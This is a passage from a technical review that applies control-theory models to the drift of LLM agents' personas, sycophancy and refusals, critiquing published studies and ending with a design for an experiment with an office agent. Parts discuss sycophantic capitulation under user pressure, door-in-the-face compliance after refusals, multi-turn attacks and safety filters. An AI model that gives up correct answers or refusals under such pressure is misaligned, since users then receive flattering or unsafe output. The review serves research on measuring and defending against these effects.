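| Saturating ratio, Mixtral 8×7B | 5.06 | 58.42° |
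| Similar triangles, GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00° |

In 15 of the 25 combinations of model and problem, the phase error is below 1°. Mixtral's gain on the interest questions differed from 1 by an average of 8.42, and since a gain can't be negative, its answers must have swung far too widely. They did so with almost no phase error, as a memoryless but badly distorted response would. A model that averaged over recent questions would have a gain below 1 and a clear lag. The large phase errors are concentrated in a few combinations, where irregular mistakes are the most likely cause.

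The benchmark measures how accurately a model's answers follow small changes in a problem. To measure lag in an agent, the experimenter has to keep all the steps in one conversation. Sending the same message as the input rises and again as it falls would then directly test memory, since a memoryless agent should give the same average response to both.

### A mood with built-in momentum

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, provides a case where the equations are known. Software outside a 7-billion-parameter model stored a mood for the agent. At each turn, a program scored the sentiment of the dialogue from a list of words, the software updated the mood, and the prompt told the model what the mood was. With m(t) for the mood, s(t) for the sentiment score and μ for the momentum, the update is

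m(t+1) − m(t) = μ·[m(t) − m(t−1)] + (1 − μ)·[s(t) − m(t)].

The mood keeps a fraction μ of its last change and also moves toward the latest sentiment. Collecting terms gives

m(t+1) = 2μ·m(t) − μ·m(t−1) + (1 − μ)·s(t).

To find the poles, set s to zero and try m(t) = zᵗ. The result is

z² − 2μz + μ = 0,

with solutions z = μ ± i·√(μ(1 − μ)). The poles are complex for every μ between 0 and 1, so any momentum makes the mood oscillate. Their size is √μ, and the cosine of their angle is also √μ.

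| Momentum μ | Period | Time for swings to shrink to 37% | Gain at that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.6 turns | 9 turns | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 27.9 turns | 39 turns | 4.5 |

For very slow inputs, the gain is 1 at either setting, so a sweep over frequencies would show a peak, called a resonance, where the mood swings more than the input. The first-order example is low-pass and has no peak.

Subaharan used a fixed 25-turn dialogue rather than a periodic input. The user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With μ = 0 or 0.8, the mood became positive again at around turn 14 in all five runs. With μ = 0.95, it stayed negative to the end in all five runs.

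The poles help explain this failure to recover, because half a cycle at μ = 0.95 takes about 14 turns and the swings fade very slowly. But they may not fully explain it, because if the sentiment score were −1 from turn 6 to turn 13 and zero afterwards, then by the equation the mood would rise above zero at turn 24, just before the dialogue ended.

Feedback through the model could explain the rest. The prompt includes the mood, so a bad mood can make the next reply more negative, which lowers the next sentiment score. If half of the current mood carried over into that score, the period would lengthen to about 40 turns, and the mood would still be far below zero at turn 25. Fitting poles to the recorded mood would therefore measure the combined effect of the update rule and the model.

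Subaharan concludes that the change in the user's tone determines when the mood recovers, because recovery coincided with the reconciliation. But with μ = 0.8, the mood also swings back without a reconciliation. After a single hostile message at turn 6, it would be positive again by turn 13. Starting the reconciliation at different turns in different runs would distinguish these two explanations.

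The control runs had no stored mood, and their sentiment stayed near zero throughout. They had little to recover from, although the results list them as failing to recover in all five cases. In the other runs, the main output was the stored mood, not an independent measure of the agent's persona. The oscillation comes from a rule that Subaharan wrote, so it is not evidence that language models have emotional momentum of their own.

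### Late reminders can cause oscillation

A system that corrects an agent can make it oscillate. Suppose a monitor scores the agent's persona, but the reminder based on that score arrives several turns later. By then the agent may have recovered, so the reminder pushes it too far the other way.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzes this problem for groups of agents that exchange claims while a verifier corrects their errors. In the linear model, each component of the error follows

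x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−δ),

where β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay. When a is close to 1 and the delay is two turns, a correction stronger than about 0.62 makes the oscillation grow, with a cycle of about ten turns. With a delay of five turns, the limit falls to about 0.29 and the cycle lengthens to about 22 turns. In this model, an experimenter with slow measurements should use gentler reminders.

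There is little evidence that ordinary reminders cause such cycles in real agents. In one of Itkin's experiments, outside code calculated the delayed correction to a numerical estimate, and the prompt included an instruction to follow it. Errors varied more with the longer delay in five of six models. This suggests that the agents passed on a signal from the code, but not that they would respond to a normal correction in the same way. A larger study, which used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, could not establish whether a five-turn delay made errors vary more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

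### Cycles without a periodic input

A periodic input can produce a forced oscillation in an agent's behavior. In a stable linear time-invariant system, that oscillation dies out once the input stops. If the agent's behavior keeps oscillating at a steady amplitude without the input, the oscillation is self-sustained, which would be evidence against a stable linear model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that repeated paraphrasing can produce cycles in text. They had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The wording soon began to alternate between two groups of similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier, with an average similarity of 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. Text that had stopped changing would also score high on this measure, but a comparison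 of every pair of rounds showed clear alternation.

The cycle persisted when one of four prompts was picked at random each round, and when the rounds alternated between four models. However, each round started only from the previous paraphrase. An agent that keeps its full transcript can detect that it is repeating itself, so it may not cycle in the same way.

There is also evidence of cycles in actions. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents (2026)* covers pairs of agents that repeatedly chose between two actions. Its score is the share of choices that match the one from two rounds earlier and differ from the last one. Coin flips would average 0.25, and neither constant choices nor irregular switching could score 1. The median score was 1 for every combination of model and game. In a game called Harmony, both agents switched at all nine opportunities in 591 of 600 pairs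 of Qwen models. The cycle could come from how the two agents respond to each other, and a choice between two moves is very different from a persona or a long-term goal.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found more complicated behavior in a more artificial loop. The prompt stayed fixed, and after each step the model received a probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added to the model's activations. Jones proved that a stable eight-step cycle exists for a model with half a billion parameters. At another setting, stable two-step and three-step cycles coexist, and the starting point determines which one appears.

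Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 periodic ones. Jones points out that ordinary text generation with a growing context is a different system from these loops. But if an agent behaved chaotically, an undisturbed run and its exact copy could diverge even without random sampling, which would make paired controls less reliable.

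### A test with alternating pressure and reminders

We found no measured frequency response of an agent's persona, goal adherence or refusals. The closest claim is in *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation (2025)*, which describes sentence length rising and falling rhythmically, with timing that depends on the persona. But the formula behind this description contains a sine term, so the rhythm is assumed rather than measured as a response to an input.

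An experimenter could test for lag or oscillation by alternating blocks of pressure and reminders in one continuous conversation, for instance eight turns of each, repeated five times. The pressure could come from a user who urges the agent to drop its persona, and the reminders could restate the persona. Each turn, the experimenter would probe a copy of the agent, then discard the copy. Messages in both kinds of block should be equally long, and the agent's tasks should come in random order so that difficult ones don't coincide with the pressure.

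Comparing several block lengths would show whether the agent has memory. The table compares the earlier example, a = 0.8, with a memoryless agent that reaches the same final levels, counting pressure as +1 and reminders as −1.

| Block length | Swing either way, a = 0.8 | Turns after a switch before the score crosses zero, a = 0.8 | Swing either way, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
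| 4 turns | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 8 turns | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 16 turns | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5 |

Alternating blocks of equal length form a square wave, which contains a sine wave at the main frequency plus odd harmonics. The input has no second harmonic, so a second harmonic in the score would be a sign of nonlinearity. For instance, the agent might lose its persona quickly under pressure and recover it slowly after reminders. But an input with only two levels can't show whether twice the pressure has twice the effect, so the experimenter also has to repeat the test at a different strength.

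A score that rises and falls with the input blocks could be a simple forced response. It could also come from an agent with its own damped oscillation, or from a self-sustained cycle that has synchronized with the input. Three changes to the experiment would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Change | Forced response only | Damped oscillation | Self-sustained oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
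| Change the block length | Follows the new period | Follows it, with larger swings near its own period | Keeps its own period, or locks onto a nearby one |
| Stop the blocks | Returns without swinging | Swings die out | Swings continue at a steady size |
| Use neutral messages from the start | No regular cycle | Irregular swings caused by noise | Regular cycle |

For the runs with neutral messages, the experimenter should fit each run separately and then average the fitted heights. Self-sustained cycles can start at different points in different runs, so if the scores were averaged first, the peaks of some cycles would cancel the troughs of others. Even pure noise gives a fitted height above zero, so a real cycle's height has to be clearly higher than those at neighboring frequencies.

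A language model could learn the schedule, because every earlier block is still in its context. After several cycles, it might return to its persona before the reminder arrives, which would make the lag look too short. It might even keep alternating after the blocks stop, continuing the pattern in the transcript. To check for this, the experimenter could compare the first two cycles with later ones, or vary the block lengths at random so that the model can't predict the next switch.

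## Where do the assumptions of linearity and time invariance fail?

A linear time-invariant (LTI) model assumes that responses scale with the input and add when inputs are combined, and that the same input produces the same response whenever it arrives. A stable LTI model also settles at a single level for each constant input, and the usual fitting methods assume that the input doesn't depend on the output. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, an agent that learns the schedule of its reminders responds differently to the tenth cycle than to the first, so it isn't time-invariant.

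### Scaling and additivity

To test scaling, an experimenter doubles a disturbance and checks whether the response doubles at every later turn. Additivity takes four copies of the same agent. One receives disturbance A, one receives B, one receives both and one receives neither. The interaction is

I(k) = y(both) − y(A) − y(B) + y(neither),

k turns after the disturbance, and for an LTI agent it is zero apart from noise. It combines four noisy averages, so it is less precise than a paired difference. In the first-order example with noise of 0.5 per turn, 100 runs of each kind give a standard error of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the difference between two conditions.

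*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports figures that come close to such a test. A scripted user pressed a model to accept a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, starting with a weak suggestion and ending with strong insistence. The user then asked the model to ignore all this and answer factually. Shnaidman measured the gap, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer after this request minus the probability it assigns without any pressure. For five combinations of model and question set with large gaps, Shnaidman deleted some of the pressure before the final answer.

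| Pressure left in the context | Average gap | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | |
| Weak | 0.278 | 0.277 |
| Weak and medium | 0.408 | 0.130 |
| Weak, medium and strong | 0.462 | 0.054 |

Each step adds less, even though the strongest message is also the most recent. This looks like saturation, but Shnaidman didn't measure the effect of the strongest message alone. If it were only 0.054, the effects would add exactly.

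#### A fixed nonlinearity before or after the linear part

The model in an earlier section, which applies a curved function g(u) to the input u and is otherwise linear, is called a Hammerstein model. A Wiener model reverses the order. Its hidden state responds linearly to the input, and a fixed curve then converts that state into the score.

Wiener and Hammerstein models can look alike after a single dose, but they predict different decay curves. Suppose the hidden state in a Wiener model keeps 80% of its displacement each turn and the score can't exceed 1. A dose that moves the state by 1 gives scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.64 on successive turns, and the score reaches 0.5 after 3.1 turns. A dose that moves the state by 4 keeps the score at 1 for seven turns, and the score takes more than nine turns to reach 0.5. The experimenter would conclude that large doses fade more slowly, even though the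 state decays at the same rate. In a Hammerstein model, the decay curve has the same shape for every dose.

Two pulses at different turns also distinguish the models. Their effects add exactly in a Hammerstein model, because each pulse passes through the curve separately, but generally not in a Wiener model.

A nonlinear curve applied to the output of a linear system can produce a threshold as well as saturation. Suppose each message adds 2 to a hidden belief score, and the probability of some behavior is an S-shaped (logistic) function of that score. If the score starts at −4, successive messages raise the probability from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The first message seems to have much less effect than the second, although both change the belief score by the same amount.

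Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such S-shaped curves when they gave Llama-3.1-8B increasing numbers of examples in its context. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, shifted the curves. They explain both effects as changes in one underlying belief, and their model of that belief predicted the curves for steering strengths left out of the fit. The S-shape appears when they plot behavior against N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, so each later example adds less evidence. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. This is good evidence that a simple curve can correct a failure of scaling, but the examples were all in one context, so it provides little evidence about how a belief fades over later turns.

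### Time invariance

The direct test of time invariance is to inject the same text at, say, turn 20 and turn 200, each time with its own paired control, and compare the two responses. The agent should have the same score before both injections. Otherwise the later response could be weaker only because the score was already near its ceiling, which would make a nonlinear agent look time-varying.

A growing context is one reason to expect the same message to have a different effect later in a run. A 200-token message makes up 9% of the context if 2,000 tokens precede it, and 0.2% if 100,000 do. Truncation can restore time invariance, because once the window is full, every message of the same length takes up the same share and stays for the same number of tokens. Summarization works against time invariance. If the software summarizes the context every 50 turns, a message that arrives just after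 a summary keeps its original wording for almost 50 turns, and one that arrives just before the next summary keeps it for only one or two. Ding and colleagues found that such summaries hardly changed the persona gap, but that gap came from a whole session, so the effect of a single message could still depend on when it arrives.

Memory systems can also make an agent's behavior vary between turns. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) describes an agent's state as its context, memory store, policy flags and retrieved documents. The paper distinguishes stored information from active information, which can affect the next reply. A privacy rule in the memory store is inactive until the software puts it in the context. The agent might therefore follow the rule at turn 40 and ignore it at turn 41, depending only on what the software retrieved.

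#### Models with changing parameters

If the cause of the change is measurable, the experimenter can include it in the model. For a growing context of length L(t), one candidate is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·(L₀/L(t))·u(t),

where L₀ is the length at the start. When the context has grown fourfold, the same message has a quarter of its original effect. Engineers call this a linear parameter-varying model. The formula is only a guess about dilution, and the early and late injections would test it.

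A switched model suits sudden changes better. It has separate values of a and b for each mode, such as coding and emotional conversation, where Lu and colleagues saw very different amounts of persona drift. The software can log some switches, such as a summary or a memory retrieval, but the experimenter has to infer others from the text. Each mode needs its own data, and short stretches within a mode give badly biased estimates of the pole, for the same reason that the eight-turn records in *Drift No More?* do.

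#### Daily and weekly cycles in a hosted model

A company's servers may process the same agent text differently at different hours. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They scored 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and found no long-term trend, but they attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, with a total swing of 0.14 points.

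They suspect that the company uses cheaper processing when demand is high, for example by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed model. They didn't test this, but suggest comparing several companies' models with one that runs locally.

The evidence for the cycles themselves is weaker than the 20% suggests. The analysis compares each of about 87 frequencies with its own 95% threshold, so four or five should pass by chance, and six did. The spread of the scores is also close to what sampling alone would produce. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.082. The published figures imply an actual value of about 0.083, but it would be about 0.091 if real cycles made up a fifth of the variance.

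Precautions are still easy to take. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over whole weeks. In an experiment on drift, running each disturbed copy at the same time as its control cancels any cycle that raises or lowers both scores equally. It doesn't cancel a change in how strongly the model responds to the disturbance, so the disturbances should also be spread over different hours.

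### More than one equilibrium

With a constant input u, the first-order example can settle only at b·u/(1 − a). A real agent might have several stable levels, perhaps its assigned persona and a drifted one, and which one it reaches would then depend on where it starts. The rule

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.2·(y(t) − y(t)³)

has stable levels at −1 and +1, with a threshold at 0. Near −1 it behaves almost like a linear system with a pole at 0.6. The table shows how far the score is from −1 after a pulse.

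| Size of pulse | Linear prediction after 3 turns | Actual distance after 3 turns | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 2 |

The linear model is roughly right for the smallest pulse but does not predict the second level. The responses to pulses of 0.9 and 1.1 also look similar for the first few turns, so a short record might not show that one of them has changed the agent permanently.

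#### Attractor states in conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each debate was between two copies of the same model or two different models. They converted the replies into embeddings and removed the average for each topic, so that what remained mostly reflected style and manner.

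When models debated themselves, their replies started in a shared region, then each model's replies moved toward a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither side had an assigned position, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. The regions correspond to recognizable habits. For example, a judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average score of 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next-highest model.

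Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". They support this with a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. They interpret values above 1 as separation, and the eight models scored from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of both groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. Two models with identical distributions of replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths and the differences in style are better evidence that the regions differ.

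Even clearly separate regions wouldn't show that any one model has several equilibria. Each model is a different system, and two linear systems with different parameters usually settle at different levels.

Debating a different model can move a model's endpoint. Over 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to move least toward its partners and GPT-4.1 nano most. That ranking is less certain, because Ko and Geiping subtract the same self-play reply when they calculate both a model's movement and the direction of its partner. Random variation in that reply makes the model appear to move toward its partner even if the partner has no influence, so a model with more variable replies looks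 easier to move.

A linear model can also explain this movement, because a different partner supplies a different input. To look for a second equilibrium, an experimenter could replace the partner with a copy of the language model after 20 turns and let the debate continue. If the language model has only one equilibrium, it should return to its usual region, perhaps slowly. If it stays where the partner left it, it may have more than one.

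Simhi and colleagues describe persistent behavior as a "geometric trap". They measured the angle between a model's average activations when a behavior was present and when it was absent. Across three models and six datasets, larger angles went with greater turn-to-turn persistence (rank correlation 0.78). When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared but the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle alone doesn't make a behavior persist. Their two-state model also reaches the same long-run refusal rate from any starting state.

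### Hysteresis or lag

An agent shows hysteresis if its behavior depends on how the input reached its present value. After the pressure is removed, the score stays at a new level however long the experimenter waits, whereas a score that only lags eventually returns to its original level.

Lag and hysteresis look alike when the input changes quickly. If pressure rises and falls as a sine wave, a plot of score against pressure forms a loop in both cases. As the cycle slows, the area of a loop caused by lag shrinks toward zero, while a loop caused by hysteresis keeps some of its area. In the first-order example, which has no hysteresis, the loop has an area of 8.2 when a cycle takes 20 turns, 2.4 when it takes 200 turns and 0.25 when it takes 2,000.

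Subaharan measured "affective hysteresis" as the area between the fall and the recovery of the agent's stored mood. The area was zero without a stored mood, 4.36 with a first-order rule, and 6.85 and 21.19 with momentum of 0.8 and 0.95. These rules are linear and stable, so with an independent input they produce only lag, and the area grows mostly because the rules respond more slowly.

#### Restoring an edited self-description

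Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether an agent recovers after someone undoes a change to its self-description. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited version called for concise, decisive ones. While the edited version was in place, the agent handled requests from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory.

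A judge scored how decisive the agent was on five tasks, such as approving a contract. The score was 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The hysteresis ratio is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

so about two-thirds of the change remained.

In a later pilot, Tallam replaced the judge with the distance between embeddings and used two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. Tallam points out that these ratios can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of having any extra text in the context, because no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory.

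That missing control matters, but adding it wouldn't settle the question. As Tallam notes, the company's interface keeps nothing between calls, so restoring the description and clearing the memory gives the model exactly its original input. Its behavior would then have to recover, apart from sampling noise.

A more informative control would keep the memory but never edit the description. In the later pilot, the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance. The restored agent therefore had the same input as a never-edited agent given those 50 items, so the ratios of 0.78 and 0.80 measure only the effect of the items. In the judge-scored experiment, the agent chose what to store, so the edit could have influenced its memory. But an unedited agent would also have met users who wanted quick, confident answers, and might have stored much the same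 preferences.

#### Asking a model to forget

Shnaidman compared keeping the history with removing it. The full study covers 14 combinations of seven open models and two sets of 500 questions. A combination counts as recovered only if it passes five criteria, including a gap of at most 0.025 and almost no loss of accuracy.

| Action after the pressure | Recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
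| User admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| System message warns about the pressure | 2 |
| Model is told to verify its answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the task replaces the history | 12 |
| Software deletes the pressure | 14 |

The low counts partly reflect the strict criteria. On one question set, the average probability Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answers rose from 0.10 to 0.93 under pressure, then fell to 0.11 after a request to ignore the pressure. On the other set, Mistral-7B's rose from 0.09 to 0.92 and fell only to 0.75. Conversation length wasn't the cause, since neutral conversations left a gap of about −0.01.

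Shnaidman's experiment doesn't show hysteresis in the engineering sense, although he calls the remaining gap "sycophancy hysteresis". The false claims were still in the context, so the input had not returned to its original value. The models also answered immediately after the request, so the gap might have faded over later turns. Deleting the pressure also deleted the model's own earlier answers, so the comparison can't show which of the two sustained the error.

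New text can overcome the effect of old text that is still in the context. When Shnaidman kept the pressure but added trusted evidence derived from the answer key, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. In a linear model, the added evidence would be a strong opposing input rather than a return to the original state.

If an agent's whole state is text, restoring all of that text restores its behavior, apart from differences caused by sampling or changes in the hosted model. Whether the agent shows hysteresis therefore depends on which part of the text the experimenter treats as the input. If the self-description is the input and the memory is part of the agent, a lasting change in memory can count as hysteresis.

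### When the input reacts to the output

A user who notices that an agent is drifting may push harder or correct it. The agent's output then affects its next input, and in an ordinary regression the user's reaction can look like the cause of the agent's behavior.

Suppose hard tasks raise an agent's drift score, and 80% of any such rise remains on the next turn. The user's messages have no effect on the score, but the user's insistence, u(t), equals the previous score, y(t − 1). Regressing the score on insistence gives a slope of 0.8. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it, because the noise that raised the score also raised the next input.

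Feedback can also make it impossible to separate the agent from the user. In the first-order example, with a = 0.8 and b = 1, suppose the user always corrects the agent with u(t) = −0.3·y(t). The score then follows

y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + noise.

The data fit a = 0.8 with b = 1 and a = 0.5 with b = 0 equally well. The first pair of values describes a slow agent that the user can influence, and the second describes a fast agent on which the user has no effect.

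Randomizing part of the input solves this problem. The software could have a simulated user write a gentle and a firm version of each message, then choose between them by coin flip. In the example, the input becomes −0.3·y(t) + r(t), where r(t) is the random part. The agent now receives different messages at the same score, so a regression on both the score and the message can estimate a and b separately. In the hard-task case, the coin flips are independent of difficulty, so comparing the scores after gentle and firm messages gives the correct effect of zero.

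Even when a message is randomized, the user can still react to what follows it, so a simple average of later scores measures the combined response of the agent and the user. In the example, this combined response keeps 50% of its size each turn, while the agent's response alone would keep 80%.

The debates in Ko and Geiping contain this kind of feedback, since each model responds to text it helped shape. To measure one model alone, an experimenter could give it a partner's messages from a different debate on the same topic. Some of those messages would fit the conversation less well, but they would not depend on what the model had said.

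### Markov chains for answers that change

A two-state Markov chain, like the one used earlier for refusals, can also describe answers that switch between correct and incorrect. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns. If p is the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong and r the chance that a wrong one becomes correct, the pole is 1 − p − r and accuracy settles at r/(p + r).

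He et al. estimated p and r from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For mathematics questions with "Think again" as the follow-up message, the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, about a third of Gemini's largest observed decline. When they repeated 500 questions without any challenge, Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of its decline came from the follow-up messages.

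The long-run predictions go far beyond the data. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but He and colleagues predict a long-run accuracy of 25.8%. These numbers imply a half-life of at least 16 turns, so most of the predicted decline would happen after the experiment ended.

A chain fitted to many questions can also appear to have memory when no answer affects the next. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and guesses independently on the other half, with a 50% chance of being right each time. When all questions are pooled, the chance of a correct answer is 83% after a correct one and 50% after a wrong one, which gives a pole of 0.33. The chance is 90% after two correct answers but 50% after a wrong answer followed by a correct one, so the next answer seems to depend on the last two.

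Simhi and colleagues also fitted chains to behaviors other than refusal. In open models, the poles were 0.14 and 0.33 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.12 and 0.13 for factual errors. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had poles from about zero to 0.40 on the same datasets. The questions were again ordered by similarity, so these values are probably too high. A better model would let the jump probabilities depend on the question and the latest message, but it would need more parameters.

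### Linear models in lifted coordinates

Some nonlinear systems become linear when the experimenter adds the right quantities to the state. Suppose

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t)

w(t+1) = 0.5·w(t) + x(t)².

The x² term makes this system nonlinear. But if we treat v = x² as a third variable, then v(t+1) = 0.64·v(t), and all three equations are linear in x, w and v. Koopman methods generalize this idea. An exact linear description may need infinitely many added variables, so researchers choose a finite set and check how well it predicts.

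*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* uses such models to classify replies as safe or unsafe. It fits one model to how safe text moves from token to token in an embedding space and another to how unsafe text does, then labels a new reply by which model predicts it better. On 12,000 test samples, the method reached an F1 score of 77.0%, compared with 86.8% for a language model fine-tuned for the task. F1 combines the share of flagged replies that are unsafe with the share of unsafe replies that are flagged. Adding a model of the prompt's tokens helped with one embedding model but lowered some scores with another.

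This is a respectable result for a linear method, but a classifier only needs one model to predict better than the other, so both could predict badly.

Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, explain that dynamics can help tell two systems apart because the systems can produce the same overall distribution of values in a different order. With equal noise, for example, poles of 0.8 and −0.8 give the same average and variance, but the first series changes slowly while the second tends to cross the average at every step. They prove that the error of a prediction-based classifier falls exponentially with the length of the text.

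The proof assumes that both systems are linear, stable and unchanging, with independent Gaussian noise. Akrout and Wilson checked that prediction errors on real text were roughly Gaussian, but a bell-shaped histogram doesn't show that successive errors are independent. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether an agent is close to linear. The method could still be useful for measuring drift if someone fitted one model to turns in which an agent kept its persona and another to turns in which it had lost it.

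### Learned state models in safety filters

More flexible methods learn a state from examples instead of relying on a chosen set of variables. *TRACE* (2026) tests a filter, developed by Hu and colleagues, that summarizes a dialogue as an embedding and learns a boundary between safe and unsafe states. Before a turn goes through, the filter predicts whether that turn would push the dialogue across the boundary. The filter was trained on dialogues from four kinds of multi-turn attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, but *TRACE* used it to protect Llama-3.1-8B, which was not in the training data.

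*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single model. It learns curved boundaries from labeled activations, whereas earlier work used flat ones. It then steers the activations toward the safe side of these boundaries while the model generates text.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) models the relationship between a user and a system as a hidden state that the system's replies can change. The method allows a reply only if at least one useful continuation keeps the risk of reaching a harmful stage below a limit. This condition must hold under several models of the user, a sensible precaution because the user's reactions are uncertain. The guarantee depends on one of those models being close to the truth.

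A filter can work without an accurate model of drift because it only has to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. A low rate of harmful replies therefore doesn't show that the learned state would predict an agent's score 20 turns later.

### When a local linear model is still useful

Most smooth nonlinear systems respond almost linearly over a small enough range. In the example with two equilibria, a linear model describes how small departures from the persona fade, but not how large a push would make the agent lose the persona.

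The disturbances have to be small, but not so small that noise hides their effects. Halving the size of a pulse quadruples the number of runs needed to measure its effect with the same relative precision. The agent also has to start near the same score each time and do the same kind of work. The time window should be short enough that the context doesn't grow much and no summary or memory update changes the state partway through, unless the fitted model accounts for these changes.

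The experimenter should then test the fitted model on new data, for example by using the response to single pulses to predict the score over ten turns of steady pressure. The prediction should beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the score won't change, by a margin larger than the stochastic floor. If it does, the experimenter can repeat the test with stronger pressure until the prediction fails, to find the range of inputs for which the model is reliable.

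## How would one run a full identification experiment on an agent?

The design below is a worked example with invented effect sizes. The agent is an office assistant with tools for email, files and payments. The experiment measures how much one pushy message from the user reduces how often the agent refuses borderline requests, and how fast that effect fades.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
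| Model | One dated version, at its default sampling settings |
| Context-update rule | Keep the system prompt and the latest 20,000 tokens, with no summaries |
| Turn | One scripted office task, about 1,000 tokens |
| Warm-up | 20 turns without pressure |
| Input | One extra sentence per turn, pushy (1) or neutral (0), of equal length |
| Probe | Ten borderline requests after each turn, each put to a separate copy of the agent |
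| Stopping turn | 40 turns after the warm-up, whatever happens |
| Runs | 60 scenarios with four conversations each |

### What to fix before the first run

The experimenter needs a model version that won't change during the study. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine commercial models, and only one had a name that referred to a fixed version.

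The 20,000-token limit keeps the context at a constant length once the warm-up has filled it. Constant length matters because, in the padding experiments by Hadeliya and colleagues, refusal rates rose in one model and fell in another as the context grew. The limit also removes each pushy sentence from the context after about 20 turns, so any effect that lasts longer must come through the agent's own replies.

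Applying pressure only after a warm-up also keeps its effect separate from the rise in safety that can occur over an agent's first tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave agents a harmful request after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks. Llama-3.3-70B acted safely 23.6% of the time when the harmful request came first, 46.2% after one task, 59.7% after ten and 61.9% after twenty. When Sun and colleagues kept the tasks but replaced the agent's replies with short agreeable ones, the rate after twenty tasks was 86%. All conversations therefore need the same kind of warm-up, with real replies.

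Borderline requests are hard to find. Jordan searched 7,664 prompts for ones that a model refused in some fresh conversations but not in others, and found only 9 to 144 per model. Four samples per request are also a rough filter, because a request that the agent refuses 90% of the time still gets mixed responses about a third of the time. The experimenter should therefore measure the refusal rates again after choosing the requests, as Jordan did.

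Each probe goes to a copy of the session that is then discarded, because a probe left in the conversation could change the agent's later behavior. Jordan's results show how large that effect could be. Claude Opus 5 complied with a small request 65.8% of the time after refusing a larger version, compared with 29.3% when the small request came first. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusing the larger request first lowered the rate from 24.7% to 1.7%. The copy has to include the files and the mailbox so that the agent can act on the request without changing the live session.

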